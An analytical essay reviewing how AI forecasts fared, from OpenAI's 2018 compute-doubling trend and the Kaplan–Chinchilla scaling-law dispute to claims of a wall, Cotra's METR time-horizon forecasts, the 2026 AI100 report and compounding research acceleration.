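OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It counted the operations directly where a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of full speed. Over that period, compute in the largest runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months.

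OpenAI wrote in the post that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last, and that cost would eventually limit it. But the hardware for the largest runs still cost only a few million dollars, and OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

Growth in training compute slowed almost immediately. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Returning to the trend would have taken a run with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Growth then resumed at a lower rate than the original trend. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. At that rate, compute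 grows about 3,000× in five years, compared with about 200,000× at the earlier trend's doubling time of 3.4 months.

The choice of systems is part of the explanation. *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute* repeated the analysis with 31 models from nearly the same period and got a similar doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI had not miscalculated. But the post favours splitting the data into two trends. Compute doubled every 3.0 months for seven unusually large projects, starting in late 2015, and every 4.5 months for the other 24 models. A reader's comment on the post points out that AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system. AlphaGo Zero used twice that much within the year, then held the record until August 2021. Two outliers at the end of a series can make its slope much steeper. When Epoch AI left both out, it still found that frontier growth had slowed around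 2018, to 4.2× a year.

The other part is money. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, calculated the cost of staying on the 2018 trend at the cloud prices of the time. By October 2022, a single training run would have cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, and by June 2026 it would have cost more than US annual GDP. If compute per dollar had doubled every two years, the cost would have passed GDP only 11 months later. They concluded that the trend would break within three years at the latest, and perhaps already had. Extending their version of the trendline to July 2025 gives about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

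The slower trend has held up better. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, growth of 4× a year gives 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 4 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra's. Epoch AI estimates that training the two models took 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. However, Epoch made this comparison in 2024, after both models were released. Data from before GPT-3 would have supported growth rates from 3.2× to 6.9× a year, depending on which models were included. Forecasts for Gemini Ultra's release date would then have ranged from about 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

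### Kaplan's advice on model size

Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated their 2020 scaling laws from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is training compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text. Developers trained most of the very large models of the following years, including GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion), on about 300 billion tokens.

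Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power of about 0.5, a lower exponent than Kaplan's, so the two rules diverge as compute increases. With a thousand times more compute, the model would be 155 times larger and train on 6.5 times as much text under Kaplan's rule, while both would grow 32-fold under Hoffmann's. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

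This revision also meant that text would become scarce sooner. If compute grows 5× a year, the amount of text required grows 2.2× a year under the revised rule, compared with 1.5× under Kaplan's.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had erred by using the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. The learning rate sets the size of each parameter update, and developers usually lower it as a run nears its end. Two later papers found that the schedule explained little of the difference between the two teams' results.

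Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of it to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. A language model has an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this table out because models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single trend. In a large model the table hardly matters, but in a small one it can contain most of the parameters. Pearce and Song fitted the relation

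N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number of parameters outside the table. A model with N = 1 million has 5.7 million parameters in total, and one with N = 10 million has 20 million. The counted size has grown tenfold, but the whole model has grown only 3.5-fold. If the best amount of text grows in line with the whole model, it will seem to grow much more slowly than model size.

To check whether this was enough to mislead Kaplan's team, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, and counted parameters Kaplan's way. With the original constants, they got a fitted exponent of 0.74, although the formula implies 0.46 when every parameter is counted. The refitted constants gave 0.78 instead of 0.51. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.74 when they counted Kaplan's way and 0.49 when they counted every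 parameter.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's setup in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, then corrected one thing at a time over more than 900 training runs.

| Setup, with each correction added to the last | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
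| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

These exponents come from one set of web text, and a second set gave similar values. The last layer converts the model's internal numbers into scores for each possible next token. Leaving this layer out of the count understates compute by about 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest.

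Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's team used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. With a small compute budget, the best run would have ended before the warmup did, so small models had to train for longer than they should have. This inflated the amount of text that small runs seemed to need, so the amount appeared to grow slowly with scale.

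The two papers attribute different shares of the error to each cause, partly because they start from different exponents. Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, and the published 0.73 already included a correction for batch size. Both papers find that the errors were largest in small models, and that extrapolating from those models carried the errors over to larger models where they no longer applied.

Kaplan's team noticed that two of their results conflicted. Their results on overfitting implied that training text should grow as C^0.54, where C is training compute, which is close to Hoffmann's later answer. Their rule for allocating compute implied only C^0.26. They wrote that their laws would have to break down at or before about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Chinchilla used about two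 thirds of that compute, and its successors have continued to improve well beyond it.

### Smaller errors in the replacement

The Chinchilla results have needed corrections as well. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, examined the most popular of Hoffmann's three fitting methods. In this method, a researcher trains models of several sizes at each compute budget, fits a parabola to their losses and takes the size at its lowest point as the best. If the scaling exponents for model size and data differ, the true curve is lopsided, so this estimate is slightly wrong. The error is larger if the tested sizes are not centred on the best one. On Meta's published data for Llama 3, the method overestimated the best number of training tokens by about 60%.

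That mistake would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million. Kaplan's split would waste 73% of the compute in a run of 2023 size, based on the 3.7× gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculated for Hoffmann's split.

The Chinchilla formula also extrapolates imperfectly. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several scaling laws to runs that used little compute, then used them to predict the losses of 112 runs that used much more. The Chinchilla formula was off by about 2.3% on average, compared with 0.6% for the paper's own law. The Chinchilla formula's error was largest, at 3.5%, near the compute-optimal ratio of text to parameters. These errors matter because the reducible part of the loss is small. For a model like Chinchilla, 2.3% of the total loss is more than a quarter of the reducible loss.

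### Claims that deep learning had hit a wall

Lohn and Musser were right that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. They therefore expected progress to rely less on growing compute and more on better algorithms and hardware and on methods designed for particular applications. Their example was AlphaFold, which made a breakthrough in predicting protein structures without record amounts of compute. Better methods did matter, but growth in frontier compute only slowed to about 5× a year, and general-purpose language models remained the centre of the field.

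In March 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in an essay that deep learning was hitting a wall. He doubted that larger models would overcome unreliable reasoning and factual errors. News reports revived the idea in November 2024, when they described disappointing gains from larger pre-training runs at leading developers.

Benchmark scores kept rising after both dates. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon have both risen faster since 2024 than before. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) relays the Stanford AI Index's finding that capability is "accelerating, not plateauing". Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year.

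A narrower version of the 2024 claim, that larger pre-training runs alone no longer bring the same gains, could still be true. The faster progress coincided with more reinforcement learning and more compute for answering questions, so it does not rule this out. Developers may have reached diminishing returns on pre-training and switched to these other inputs. Neither claim came with a measure and a date, so it is hard to say exactly what would have confirmed it.

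### Forecasts of time horizons

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra explained in a later post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra set the median forecast higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40 hours.

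Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. That was halfway to the forecast's median after only one month of the year. Cotra also looked at the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra judged the forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

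METR's November figure of about a working week also casts doubt on the new forecast. If that means 40 hours, the outcome so far is well above Cotra's median, level with the original 80th percentile, and far below 100 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had replaced its tasks by then. Still, the January forecast looks less wrong than it did in February, and Cotra may have overcorrected in response to a single model whose horizon had an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

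According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, Cotra came third out of more than 400 people in a survey of forecasts about AI in 2025. The miss is therefore stronger evidence that these trends are hard to predict than that Cotra is a poor forecaster.

A writer made the other forecast in February 2026, arguing that horizons had been doubling every three and a half months because developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. Like Epoch AI in its earlier forecast, the writer thought this expansion would soon have to slow, and expected the doubling time to return to seven months by the end of 2026 or during 2027.

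METR's estimate of the doubling time in November was 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared. The forecast was also difficult to test. Over ten months, a horizon grows 7.2-fold if it doubles every 3.5 months and 2.7-fold if it doubles every seven. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end, so a comparison starting from that model could not have distinguished the two rates. The writer also said that progress might speed up instead if AI began to accelerate research, which METR now believes has happened at Anthropic.

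### A new claim about limits

In November 2026, a panel of 12 experts published the latest report of AI100, a Stanford project that assesses the state of AI every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the panel's view that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years, but that developers are now running short of fresh, good data and that the computing power behind the largest models has become too expensive. From here on, the panel thinks, progress will rely on better algorithms, on smaller models and on letting models reason for longer.

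The panel and the AI Index could both be right. The Index measured what models can do, while the panel wrote mainly about what developers put into them, and capabilities can improve faster even as an input becomes scarce. Disclosed training sets have grown slowly since 2025, which supports the panel's forecast about data. The evidence for its forecast about cost is weaker, because developers were still rapidly increasing their spending on compute in late 2026. Lohn and Musser made a similar forecast in 2022, and compute kept growing for several more years. That is a reason for caution about the panel's forecast, but the sums are now much larger, and the same limit could still arrive.

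### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | What it implied | Outcome by late 2026 | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months for several more years | Doubling every 5.2 months since 2020 | Cost, and two outliers at the end of the data |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Model size should grow much faster than text | Both should grow about equally | Small models, uncounted parameters, fixed warmup |
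| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | The 3.4-month trend would break, and progress would rely less on compute | The trend broke, but compute still grew 5× a year | Spending kept rising at a lower rate |
| Claims of a wall, 2022 and 2024 | Larger models would stop bringing major progress | Benchmark progress sped up | New training methods, and vague claims |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A time horizon of about 24 hours by December | About a working week by November | Progress faster than the long-run trend |
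| Return to a seven-month doubling time, February 2026 | A slowdown by the end of 2026 or in 2027 | 3.6 months in November | Possibly AI assistance with research |
| AI100, November 2026 | Scaling is reaching limits of data and cost | Open | – |

The table can't show how often extrapolations fail, because people remember forecasts that were famous or badly wrong and rarely write about unremarkable ones that came true. Different cases would also give a different impression. A list of claims that deep learning was about to hit a wall makes sceptics look foolish, but anyone who predicted in 2018 that the compute trend would soon slow was right. The revised forecasts of when public text runs out could count as a failure because the date moved, or as a partial success because demand for text grew roughly as expected until 2025.

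The reasons for the misses are more informative than their number. OpenAI's trend depended on spending that could not keep growing at the same rate. Kaplan's exponent described small models trained in a particular way. Someone could have found the first problem by calculating the cost, and the second by changing the training setup, before either trend failed.

Several forecasts of a slowdown correctly identified an input that could not keep growing as before, but wrongly assumed that overall progress would slow with it. Developers accepted slower growth in that input or found another way to improve their models. A limit on text or compute is therefore better evidence about that input than about overall progress. This pattern comes from a handful of cases within a few years, all while investment was growing quickly, so it might not hold if several inputs became scarce together.

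### Compounding acceleration

In November 2026, Cotra argued that the acceleration at Anthropic, if it compounds, implies superintelligence within a year, but called this extrapolation naive. It starts from METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance. Better models should speed up research further, which would produce better models sooner.

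A simplified example, separate from Cotra's calculation, shows how much depends on the compounding. Suppose that what used to be a year's worth of progress now takes six months. The table shows how long ten years' worth would take if the pace changed each time the developer completed another year's worth.

| Change in pace after each year's worth of progress | Time for ten years' worth |
|---|---|
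| None | 5 years |
| 25% faster | 2.2 years |
| Twice as fast | 1 year |

In the last row, the steps take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, so together they can never take more than a year. The starting pace matters less. As it rises from 1.3× to 3×, METR's plausible range, the total in this row falls from about 18 months to 8 months. Nobody knows how much progress superintelligence would require, but in this row the amount hardly affects the date.

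METR's estimate is almost no help in deciding which row is right, because it measures one increase in pace at one company over about a year. OpenAI's 2018 trend broke almost immediately, even though it was based on more than five years of data. Cotra's point that good ideas get harder to find is also a reason to expect weaker compounding, because AI would have to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at twice the old pace. For the pace to double again, that help would have to grow faster still, and the experiments would need compute, whose supply may soon grow more slowly.

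Earlier forecasts give no reason to dismiss the argument, though. Forecasters have several times expected a slowdown when one source of growth ran low, but another took over, and AI research labour could be the next. Cotra's own median forecast for 2026 was too low.

The possibilities should diverge fairly soon. After six months, progress would still be twice as fast as before in the first row, but 2.5 times as fast in the middle row and four times as fast in the last. An assessment as uncertain as METR's could probably distinguish the last row from the first, but not the middle row from the first.
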